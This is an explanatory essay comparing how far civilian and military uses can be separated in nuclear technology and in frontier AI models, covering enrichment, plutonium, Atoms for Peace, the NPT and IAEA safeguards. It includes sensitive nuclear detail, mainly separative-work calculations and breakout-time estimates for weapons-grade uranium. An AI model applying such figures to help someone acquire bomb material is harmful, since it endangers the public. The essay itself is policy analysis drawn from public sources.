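# Civilian and military value in frontier AI and in nuclear technology

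## What does dual use mean for a reactor, a bomb and an AI model?

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Nuclear technology is the best-known case. Splitting uranium atoms makes steam in power stations, and it also destroyed Hiroshima. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a more recent case, because a model that writes software for a bank can also write it for an army. Governments have tried since the 1950s to spread nuclear power without spreading nuclear weapons. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) recounts how several people proposed treating AI similarly after ChatGPT came out in 2022. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, wanted an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Whether such a plan makes sense depends on how far each technology's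 civilian uses can be separated from its military ones.

European Union law defines dual-use items as those that can have both civil and military uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, an official summary of the regulation, lists nuclear materials, computers, lasers and telecommunications equipment among them. This definition depends on what an item can do, while others depend on who has it and what they intend to do with it. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, by Harris, Acton and Lin, cites a 2004 report on biology from the US National Academy of Sciences, which described the problem as the same techniques being used by some people for human betterment and by others for bioterrorism. The paper also cites a proposal from researchers in Maryland that covers accidents as well as deliberate misuse. Officials can list machines and materials fairly easily, but to apply a rule about users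 and intentions, somebody has to find out what the buyer plans to do.

### Uranium in a reactor and in a bomb

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238 and only 0.7% is uranium-235, but most of the fission, or splitting of nuclei, happens in uranium-235. When a slow neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones. Each split releases energy and one or more fast neutrons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the chain reaction sustains itself.

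A power reactor holds the chain reaction at a steady rate. Control rods, made of materials that absorb neutrons, slow it down or stop it. Water (in most designs) carries off the heat, which makes steam to turn a turbine. From the turbine onward, a nuclear station works much like a coal-fired one, but it needs far less fuel. According to the IAEA's *What is Uranium?*, a piece of uranium fuel the size of a hen's egg yields as much electricity as 88 tonnes of coal.

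A bomb has to release its energy all at once, before the explosion scatters the material and ends the reaction. It therefore needs material with a high concentration of nuclei that split easily, which rules out natural uranium, and a way of bringing enough of it together very fast. The Hiroshima bomb drove two pieces of highly enriched uranium together, while the Nagasaki bomb squeezed a sphere of plutonium from all sides. In arms control, "fissile material" means material that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, which in practice is chiefly highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

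Reactor fuel and bomb material both start from uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 above the 0.7% found in nature. Modern plants feed a uranium gas into fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges. Molecules containing uranium-238 are about 1% heavier and drift towards the wall, which leaves gas slightly richer in uranium-235 nearer the middle. A long chain of centrifuges repeats the step until the gas reaches the level the customer wants. For nearly all commercial reactors that level is between 3 and 5%, according to the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20% and as weapons-grade from about 90%.

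Ordinary power-station fuel is not practical bomb material as it stands. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, explains that the critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction, rises as enrichment falls. At reactor levels, it is impractically large for any weapon that a state would have to deliver. But, as the Union of Concerned Scientists points out, the plant that made the fuel can also make bomb material if its operators reconfigure it.

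Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and anyone who wants it has to separate it chemically from the spent fuel, a process called reprocessing. Spent fuel is so radioactive that reprocessing requires heavy shielding and remote handling. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes it cannot rule out that a state could build a bomb once it has eight kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Some experts think a beginner could build one with less.

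In his nuclear chapter for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume on governance, James Acton sorts nuclear technologies by how close they are to a weapon. Enrichment and reprocessing are the most sensitive. Reactors, low-enriched fuel and spent fuel are less sensitive but still dual-use, because a state can use them in producing bomb material. Warheads are not dual-use. Acton also warns that export control uses "dual-use" in a second, confusing sense, for equipment with both nuclear and non-nuclear applications, such as a pressure sensor that would work equally well in a centrifuge plant or another kind of factory.

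He also points out that the United States first operated a reactor, separated plutonium and enriched uranium within about two years, all for the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb. Peaceful applications came after the war. On this account, nuclear power is a by-product of the bomb, and engineers and diplomats had to create whatever separation now exists between the two.

### One AI model and its many jobs

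A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, such as summarising a report, writing code or operating a computer, whereas older software did one job that a programmer had spelled out.

A frontier AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. The weights are useless at first. During training, the network produces an output for each example it receives, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error a little. A language model learns largely by predicting the next piece of a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers repeating this process over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.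 The finished model consists of its weights and a fairly short program for running them. The weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can copy and run it.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers have found it a convenient measure because it is a single number that the developer knows. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Latham & Watkins report in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that many, and 50,000 such chips, working without any loss, would need a little over three weeks. However, training compute does not indicate what a model is for.

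Pre-training, the long first phase of training, gives a model broad knowledge and skills. Developers then adapt the model. One method is fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general model that developers train further on radiological images. A defence ministry could use the same procedure with photographs of airfields, because it doesn't depend on the images being medical. Developers also fine-tune models by rewarding some answers and penalising others, which teaches the models to follow instructions and decline certain requests.

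The other way to adapt a model is to give it instructions, which leaves its weights unchanged. A company that wants a customer-service assistant can write a page of directions and connect the model to its order records. The result is an AI system, meaning a model plus the software around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on models such as GPT-5. The software may include filters that block harmful requests, but someone who obtains only the weights does not get those filters.

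Most of the money spent on developing an AI model goes into pre-training, before the model has a particular purpose, and specialising it later can be cheap. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, reportedly cost about $10,000. That second figure excludes pre-training and no doubt many other expenses.

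Dual use differs from the broader idea of what economists call a general-purpose technology. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) describes such a technology as one that is widely used, keeps improving, and makes innovation possible in the sectors that apply it. Standard examples are steam engines, electricity and semiconductors. The term describes a technology's place in the economy, so an AI model does not qualify just because it can do many tasks. Fission is dual-use, but it is little used outside power, medicine, research and propulsion. Electricity is both dual-use and general-purpose. It powers military bases as well as civilian businesses, and nobody has proposed keeping it from militaries.

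### Three questions about separation

Calling the civilian and military sides of a technology separable can mean that they exist as separate objects, that an outsider can tell them apart, or that a state can give up one and keep the other.

In shipping, the civilian object can exist without the military one. A country can own a merchant fleet and no navy, and a cargo ship needs no part of a warship to sail.

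Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use the term "distinguishability" for how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is pursuing a technology's military or civilian use. A finished destroyer is easy to recognise from its guns and launchers, but a half-built hull or a freighter with missiles hidden in its containers is harder to identify.

A state can give up some of the military value of its ships without losing their civilian value. It could promise to keep no navy, scrap its destroyers and lose little trade. But its freighters could still carry tanks, so a promise to draw no military benefit at all from shipping would require it to give up the freighters too.

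A nuclear power station can exist without a bomb, since it runs on fuel that cannot produce a nuclear explosion, and most states with nuclear power have chosen not to reprocess their spent fuel. It is much less certain that outsiders can tell the two purposes apart. India used its programme of breeder reactors, which produce more fissile material than they consume, as civilian cover to obtain a reprocessing plant that served its weapons programme, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Iran has long maintained that its enrichment is for energy and medical research, but it began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021, according to RFE/RL's *What Is Uranium Enrichment?*, while generating electricity requires about 5%. The IAEA estimates the resulting stock at 441 kilograms, according to WTOP's *A primer on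 uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026). The excess enrichment is grounds for suspicion, but it is evidence of Iran's capacity and only indirectly of its intent.

States have nonetheless often chosen not to acquire or use a military technology they could obtain, a choice called renunciation. Nine states have nuclear weapons. By Klyman and Piliero's count, the United States alone pursues nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, in which the partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium itself. Many more states use radioactive isotopes in hospitals. In the *Preface* to the American Academy volume, Rosner calls it remarkable that there have been so few major violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement in which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

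AI looks different on all three counts, at least once training has finished. A civilian chatbot can exist without a weapon, but an army would want the same weights that are used to answer a chemist's questions, so the civilian product already contains much of the military one. An outsider watching a data centre would learn little about which requests it was serving. Even if a government kept AI out of its missiles, the model in its ministries and companies could still be used for planning, intelligence or attacks on computer networks.

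In computer security, an AI model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers who want to exploit them and defenders who want to repair them first. Restrictions on the harmful use can therefore slow the protective one. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights this difficulty in its summary of the International AI Safety Report.

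Klyman and Piliero see hard lines between peaceful and military use in nuclear technology, but no narrow capability or "mode" in AI that would separate peaceful systems from harmful ones. The nuclear lines are less sharp than they suggest, and states had to agree on where to draw them. They describe bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, but some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, and Acton names France, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom among the states that have chosen to reprocess spent fuel from power stations. Even so, dozens of countries have used nuclear technology for electricity and medicine without building a bomb, and it is hard to say what a country would have to forgo to keep its use of a frontier model similarly peaceful.

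## How far can reactors be separated from bombs?

A state can get bomb material by enriching uranium or by separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Civilian power involves much of the same work, so a state with a civilian programme has already done some of it. How much it has done depends on the route and on which plants it has built for itself.

### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, power-station fuel 4.5%, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Most of the effort of reaching 90% goes into the first few percentage points, so power-station fuel is closer to bomb material than the percentages make it look.

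An enrichment plant splits its feed into a product, which is richer in uranium-235, and a leftover stream called tails, which is poorer. No uranium disappears on the way. If F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and tails, and xF, xP and xW are their fractions of uranium-235, then F = P + W, and the feed needed for a given product is

F = P (xP − xW) / (xF − xW)

It is harder to say how much work the plant has done. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* explains, a centrifuge filled with a single pure isotope would run exactly as usual and enrich nothing, so the rise in percentage is a poor measure of what the machine can do. The physicist Paul Dirac dealt with this problem in 1941 by giving each kilogram of material a value that depends only on its composition:

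V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm. The function is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the material approaches either pure isotope. "Value" here has nothing to do with price. It measures how well sorted the uranium is. Separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

S = P V(xP) + W V(xW) − F V(xF)

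The result is in kilograms, which the industry calls separative work units. According to MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), enrichment companies charge by the unit because the energy and capital needed are proportional to the number of units.

Suppose an operator enriches uranium in four steps, stopping at 4.5%, 20% and 60%, to make one kilogram at 90%. The first step leaves tails at 0.3%. The later steps leave tails at 0.711%, the natural level, so the operator can put them back into the original feed. Working backwards, one kilogram at 90% requires 1.5 kilograms at 60%, which requires 4.6 kilograms at 20%, which requires 23.6 kilograms at 4.5%. The first step therefore takes in 240.8 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails. V is 2.780 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work for this step is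 65.5 + 1,253.8 − 1,172.5 = 146.8 units. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Step | Uranium fed in (kg) | Separative work (units) | Share of total work done by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% to 4.5% | 240.8 | 146.8 | 76% |
| 4.5% to 20% | 23.6 | 30.5 | 92% |
| 20% to 60% | 4.6 | 11.5 | 98% |
| 60% to 90% | 1.5 | 4.1 | 100% |

The total is about 193 units. A plant that enriched natural uranium straight to 90%, with tails at 0.3%, would need the same amount, because mixing natural-grade tails into natural feed doesn't undo any separation.

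An enrichment plant removes most of the uranium-238 before the uranium is fit for a power station, which makes the result less surprising. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Fuel enriched to 4.5% has about 21, and uranium enriched to 20% has four.

Breakout time is the period between a state's decision to make weapons-grade uranium and the moment it has enough for one bomb. A rough estimate is the remaining separative work divided by the plant's yearly capacity. The IAEA's planning figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 corresponds to about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, which takes some 5,400 units of separative work to produce from natural uranium. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year would need about 13 months to do this. If it started with a large enough stock enriched to 4.5%, it would need three months; from 20%, about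 a month; and from 60%, the level Iran has reached, about eight days. These idealised times exclude rearranging the centrifuges, turning the gas into metal and building the weapon.

A plant of that size would be far too small for commercial power. One MIT example is an order for 20 tonnes of fuel enriched to 3%, about a year's supply for a medium-sized power reactor. Each kilogram takes a little over four units, so the whole order takes 85,000 to 90,000, enough for roughly 16 bombs by the IAEA's planning figure. A state whose own centrifuges can fuel even one power station therefore has more than enough enrichment capacity for weapons.

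China has both reactors and bombs, and outsiders have trouble telling which its new uranium enrichment plants are meant to supply. *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that satellite images suggest China is completing three large centrifuge plants, with implications for both its power stations and its weapons programme.

### The line at 20%

Uranium is legally classed as highly enriched from 20% enrichment, a limit that doesn't mark any physical change in the material. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace the number to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. The United States was about to export research reactors, and Hafstad had to recommend fuel for them. He considered uranium of up to 10% enrichment safe in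 any quantity, but proposed allowing up to 20% because the reactors would then cost little more than American ones running on weapons-grade fuel and be nearly as useful. To offset the extra risk, he also proposed a cap on how much of this material any one country could hold.

Neither limit lasted. Many customers chose the maximum enrichment, and even one of the larger research reactors came close to the cap on quantity. In 1958, the United States dropped the 20% limit and began exporting weapons-grade uranium. By 1978, it had exported almost 18 tons of highly enriched uranium for research reactors. That year it started a programme to develop replacement fuels enriched to below 20%, because it was worried about proliferation. The enrichment limit came back, but Brown and Glaser write that officials had by then forgotten the cap on quantity.

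There is also an argument against lowering the enrichment of research reactor fuel much below 20%. Less enriched fuel contains more uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium in the reactor. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, weighed the fresh uranium a reactor needs against the plutonium that builds up in its used fuel, and used that comparison to review the case for staying just below 20%. So there is some technical reasoning behind the 20% figure, but it concerns the best compromise for research reactors only.

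A line chosen this way can still be useful if few civilian customers need to cross it. Power stations use uranium enriched to levels far below it. The main exceptions are some research reactors and the production of medical isotopes, which sometimes use uranium enriched to 90%, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Submarines and aircraft carriers can also run on highly enriched fuel, but those uses are military. Worldwide, civilian stocks of highly enriched uranium were slightly more than 60 tons, and military stocks were 20 times as large, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016).

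Civilian use of highly enriched uranium has been shrinking. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2020) counts more than 100 reactors that have closed or switched to low-enriched fuel since the American programme began, and 33 countries, plus Taiwan, that no longer hold any highly enriched uranium. Each conversion removes a civilian reason for a state to enrich above 20%. Enrichment to that level therefore looks more suspicious now than it would have in 1967, when the United States exported nearly 2.7 tons of such uranium.

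Enriching uranium to weapons grade also takes time, and inspectors with access to a plant can measure what it produces. This protection works only if they know where the plant is. Centrifuge halls are already fairly compact, and lasers might make enrichment plants even easier to hide. *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (Acton, 2016) discusses plans by GE Hitachi, an American-Japanese company, for a laser plant that it said would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant. Acton asks whether a secret laser plant would be harder to find, and considers the risks extremely hard to evaluate.

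Civilian fuel is getting closer to the 20% enrichment line. Designers of many advanced reactors want high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, which contains between 5 and 20% uranium-235 and allows smaller reactor cores or longer runs between refuellings. The US government has awarded two companies $1.8 billion to produce it. Enrichment is also rising for existing reactors. Framatome, a French nuclear company, has signed a contract to supply an operating American reactor with the first commercial reload above 5%, for delivery in early 2028, according to nuclear-news' *Framatome secures first contract for higher enriched fuel* (2026).

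Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Science* that the line is in the wrong place for these fuels. They estimate that uranium becomes usable in a practical weapon at around 12% enrichment. This mattered little while HALEU went only to research reactors in small amounts, but many of the proposed power reactors would each hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms. They recommend either keeping power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12% or guarding significant quantities of anything more enriched as strictly as bomb material. They warn that other countries that adopted HALEU without such rules could be days away from a bomb.

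The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, objected to the article in its *Open letter to Science* (2024), while accepting that the risks deserve continual review. Kemp and colleagues based their estimates on unclassified data and want the weapons laboratories to check them. But their account of the history is well supported, since Hafstad never considered uranium enriched to 20% safe in unlimited quantities. Demand for HALEU is also uncertain, because many of the reactors exist only as plans or licence applications. A HALEU market would leave the 20% limit in place, but a state holding tonnes of fuel enriched to 19.75% would have done over nine-tenths of the enrichment work for a bomb without breaking any rule on enrichment level.

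### Plutonium from spent fuel

A state can avoid the enrichment problem by buying its fuel abroad, as most countries with nuclear power do, but every ordinary power reactor still makes plutonium.

When an atom of uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns within days into plutonium-239, the isotope that bomb-makers want. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of this plutonium splits and adds to the reactor's heat, and some absorbs another neutron without splitting and becomes plutonium-240. Further captures produce heavier isotopes. The share of plutonium-240 rises the longer the fuel stays in. An operator making plutonium for weapons takes the fuel out after a relatively short time, while a power company leaves it in for years to get as much energy from it as possible.

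In American usage, weapons-grade plutonium contains less than 7% plutonium-240 and reactor-grade plutonium 19% or more. Plutonium in between is called fuel-grade. These terms describe composition, not origin, and a power reactor can produce weapons-grade plutonium if the operator removes the fuel early. Most designs have to shut down to refuel, and frequent shutdowns would look odd, but some can refuel while running.

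Plutonium-240 is a problem in a weapon because it spontaneously emits neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. People in the nuclear industry have therefore often argued that plutonium from normal power-station fuel is of no practical use for bombs, which would make the civilian fuel cycle fairly harmless.

The US government maintains that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in a bomb. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* confirmed that the United States had exploded a device made with it in Nevada in 1962, with a yield below 20 kilotons. Officials had first disclosed the test in 1977. Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...*, remarks that the test's details have caused some of the fiercest arguments on the subject. In 1962, American officials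 called any plutonium with more than 7% plutonium-240 reactor-grade, and the intermediate category, fuel-grade, was added later. The government has not published the exact composition of the plutonium, which came from Britain, so sceptics can argue that it would now count as fuel-grade. Others have argued that it would also meet today's definition of reactor-grade.

The official judgement doesn't rest on that test alone. According to the Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997), virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can make a nuclear weapon, though some are less convenient and efficient than others. The department judges that using reactor-grade material mainly makes weapons more complicated to design, make and handle, rather than much less effective. The supporting data are secret, so outsiders have to take some of this on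 trust, but the department had access to the data and the industry's sceptics mostly did not.

The sceptics have a point that states prefer weapons-grade plutonium. In the 1980s, the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to turn reactor-grade plutonium into weapons-grade, which would make little sense if the difference were trivial. A government starting a weapons programme has good reason to run a reactor specially for it. But this is evidence that weapons-grade plutonium is more convenient, and a government in a hurry might settle for worse material. The IAEA applies its planning figure of eight kilograms to almost all plutonium, whatever the grade.

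Plutonium thus has no equivalent of uranium's 20% enrichment line. The more useful barrier is the need for a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium from spent fuel. Once it is separated, much less work remains, because plutonium does not need the further enrichment that low-enriched uranium would need for a bomb.

### Denaturing and dual-purpose reactors

The first official American plan for separating civilian and military uses dates from 1946, before any country had a nuclear power station. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, prepared it for a State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) divided nuclear activities into "safe" and "dangerous" ones. An activity was dangerous if it supplied raw material for bombs, produced fissile material of suitable quality and quantity, or turned that material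 into weapons, or if a small change would let it do any of these. Dangerous activities included uranium mining, enrichment, and running plutonium-producing reactors and the plants that separated the plutonium. The report proposed that an international authority run all of them.

Governments and companies could run the safe activities for themselves. The clearest case was the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and research, followed by small research reactors. The board also wanted to include some power reactors by relying on "denaturing", which meant mixing bomb material with another isotope so that it would still work as fuel but not readily explode. Removing the added isotope would take a complex plant and great skill. The board thought a government that seized the fuel of such a power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

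The board thought safe reactors would depend on dangerous plants for their fuel, so for every kilowatt from a safe reactor, the international authority would have to generate about one more. The board also wrote that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed", and that new techniques might make denatured material usable in bombs. Newspaper readers seem to have missed these qualifications. Scientists soon issued a clarification because the public had misunderstood what denaturing was and how much safety it offered.

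Denaturing has held up moderately well for uranium. Low-enriched fuel is in effect uranium-235 denatured with uranium-238, and a state without an enrichment plant can't reverse the dilution. A state that has one must still do a quarter of the enrichment work to reach weapons grade from 4.5%, and less than a tenth from 20%, as the table above shows. Denaturing plutonium would mean diluting it with plutonium-240, but this looks much less promising because the Department of Energy holds that reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a good deal of that isotope, can still be used in weapons. A modern power station would also fit the board's "safe" category poorly, because most of its fuel is uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium as the reactor runs.

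The United States took a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Lilienthal's board had seen no hope of security if nations carried on dangerous activities themselves. States later settled for roughly that arrangement, in which nations run their own plants and international inspectors check them.

Britain made weapons plutonium and electricity in the same reactors. Calder Hall, which opened in north-west England in October 1956, was the first nuclear station to supply a national grid on an industrial scale. British engineers had designed it mainly to make plutonium, with electricity as a by-product. It ran on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment, and its operators could favour plutonium or power by changing how long the fuel stayed in the reactors. In 1995, the British government announced that it had stopped producing plutonium for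 weapons, but Calder Hall went on generating electricity until 2003. An outsider trying to date the change would have learned little from the station's electricity output and would have needed its fuel records.

The United States still runs dual-purpose reactors, though for a different material. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that makes nuclear weapons more powerful, and American warheads need fresh supplies of it. Two power reactors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public company that Lilienthal once headed, produce it in special rods while supplying electricity to ordinary customers, according to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. The reactors burn low-enriched uranium, which generally can't be covered by a promise to a foreign country that the material or the enrichment technology will be used only for peaceful purposes. The United States has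 had no enrichment plant that meets this condition since 2013, so it draws on old stocks. Fuel from a foreign-designed centrifuge would work just as well in these reactors, and only the peaceful-use promise restricts it to civilian purposes.

India's 1974 nuclear test showed how weak a promise of peaceful use could be. In the 1950s, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water to slow its neutrons. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for international inspections. CIRUS ran on natural uranium and was well suited to making plutonium with little plutonium-240, which India extracted in a reprocessing plant it built itself. On 18 May 1974, Indian scientists detonated a device made with CIRUS plutonium under the desert at Pokhran. India had needed neither a power station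 nor enriched uranium to make it. The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had kept its promise. Canada had made clear before the test that it did not accept this interpretation, but India already had the reactor and the plutonium.

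## What did the Atoms for Peace bargain exchange, and how well did it hold?

India could dispute the meaning of its promise to Canada partly because no inspector had the right to check the reactor. By 1974, most other states were entering a stricter arrangement that tied civilian help to inspections. The terms of that arrangement changed considerably as it took shape between 1953 and 1968.

### From the speech to the treaty

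In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would guard this "bank" and allocate the material to medicine, agriculture and especially electricity for "power-starved areas". He wanted the Soviet Union to contribute as well as the United States, partly because material in the bank would no longer be available for bombs. He did not ask the receiving countries to renounce nuclear weapons. He also saw an advantage in being able to start the plan before countries agreed on a worldwide inspection system.

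The Statute of the IAEA, which opened for signature in October 1956, set out what recipients had to promise. A state that wanted the agency's help with a project had to agree that the help would not "further any military purpose" and to admit inspectors, with access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. The agency could also require states to deposit with it any separated plutonium beyond their immediate civilian needs, though governments have never put that power into general practice. The agency's bank of nuclear material stayed small because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. An IAEA-owned reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan received its first fuel only in 2019.

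The Statute covered projects the agency assisted and others that states asked it to inspect, so a state could have an uninspected reactor alongside an inspected one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, extended the rules to whole countries. The text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other states can join only as non-nuclear-weapon states.

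| Article | Who makes the promise | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states | To accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities |
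| III | All parties, as suppliers | To export fissile material and specialised equipment to these states only if safeguards apply |
| IV | All parties | To respect the right to peaceful nuclear energy and facilitate the fullest possible exchange of technology |
| VI | All parties | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |

States without nuclear weapons gave up the option to acquire them and accepted inspection. In return, they got a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology and a claim on other countries' help with it. They also got some assurance that their neighbours were under the same restrictions, which may have mattered more to many of them than reactors did.

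The non-nuclear states received much vaguer promises than they made. Article II is a flat ban, and Article III provides inspectors to check compliance. Article IV doesn't specify how much help a state can expect, and Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament and provides no inspectors. The treaty also doesn't mention enrichment, so some governments read Article IV's right to peaceful nuclear energy as including it, while others deny that the right extends to any particular plant.

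The Statute lists what a state can lose by breaking the terms. The IAEA's 35-state board of governors must call on the state to correct the violation and must report it to the UN Security Council. If the state doesn't comply within a reasonable time, the board can suspend assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. The agency's members can also vote to suspend the state's privileges. The NPT lists no penalties, but a supplier that kept exporting to a state outside safeguards would violate Article III.

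These penalties do much more harm to a country that depends on foreign fuel and parts than to one that can build its own centrifuges. A country can also leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### How inspectors check

Safeguards begin with a declaration. Under the standard agreement, which the IAEA drew up in the early 1970s, a state lists its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of the plants that hold it. Operators then keep accounts for each part of a plant, much as a bank does for cash, and report what comes in and goes out. At intervals they stop and measure what is actually there. The difference between the books and the measurement is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

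MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 900 and ships 850. It should have 450 kilograms left. If the staff measure 447, three kilograms are unaccounted for. The plutonium could be stuck in pipes or lost in waste, the measurements could be wrong, or somebody could have taken it.

Inspectors compare the accounts with the operator's records, count and weigh items, and take samples for analysis. Cameras and seals monitor the material between visits, so inspectors don't have to remeasure everything each time.

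The IAEA's formal aim is the timely detection of the diversion of a significant quantity of material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is its planning figure for one bomb. "Timely" depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The agency's safeguards glossary gives these estimates and goals:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
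|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

This accounting works well at a power station, where fuel comes in large, numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. It is harder at a reprocessing plant, where the plutonium is dissolved in liquid and has to be measured. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, the yearly balance is uncertain by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. More frequent balances and continuous monitoring reduce the uncertainty, but accounting alone couldn't rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. Even with perfect accounting, other governments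 would only learn of a diversion, and they would then have to decide how to respond.

### Iraq's secret plants and the submarine exclusion

Iraq exposed a larger weakness. The country belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, a research complex near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a large secret enrichment programme, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had never entered. Iraq had also started a crash effort, after invading Kuwait in 1990, to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded research-reactor fuel. It hoped to make a bomb before inspectors could stop it, but the war interrupted the work.

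The agency had been checking that the accounts were correct, and after 1991 it also tried to find out whether they were complete. In 1992, its board confirmed that inspectors could ask for special inspections at undeclared sites. The board also told states to hand over the designs of new plants when they decided to build them, rather than shortly before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors began wiping surfaces and analysing the dust, which can reveal enrichment that an operator has not reported.

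The biggest change was the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that states can choose to accept. It requires states to also declare uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and research that uses no nuclear material, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. More than 140 states have brought it into force. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, but never ratified it.

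The reforms left one legal gap. The Statute's rule for agency projects excludes any military purpose, but the NPT forbids only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives. Its safeguards cover material in peaceful activities, and a submarine reactor is military but not an explosive. Paragraph 14 of the standard agreement therefore lets a state take material out of safeguards for naval propulsion. The state must tell the agency how much material is involved, agree on arrangements for the period without safeguards, and promise not to use the material in weapons. Safeguards resume when the material returns to civilian use.

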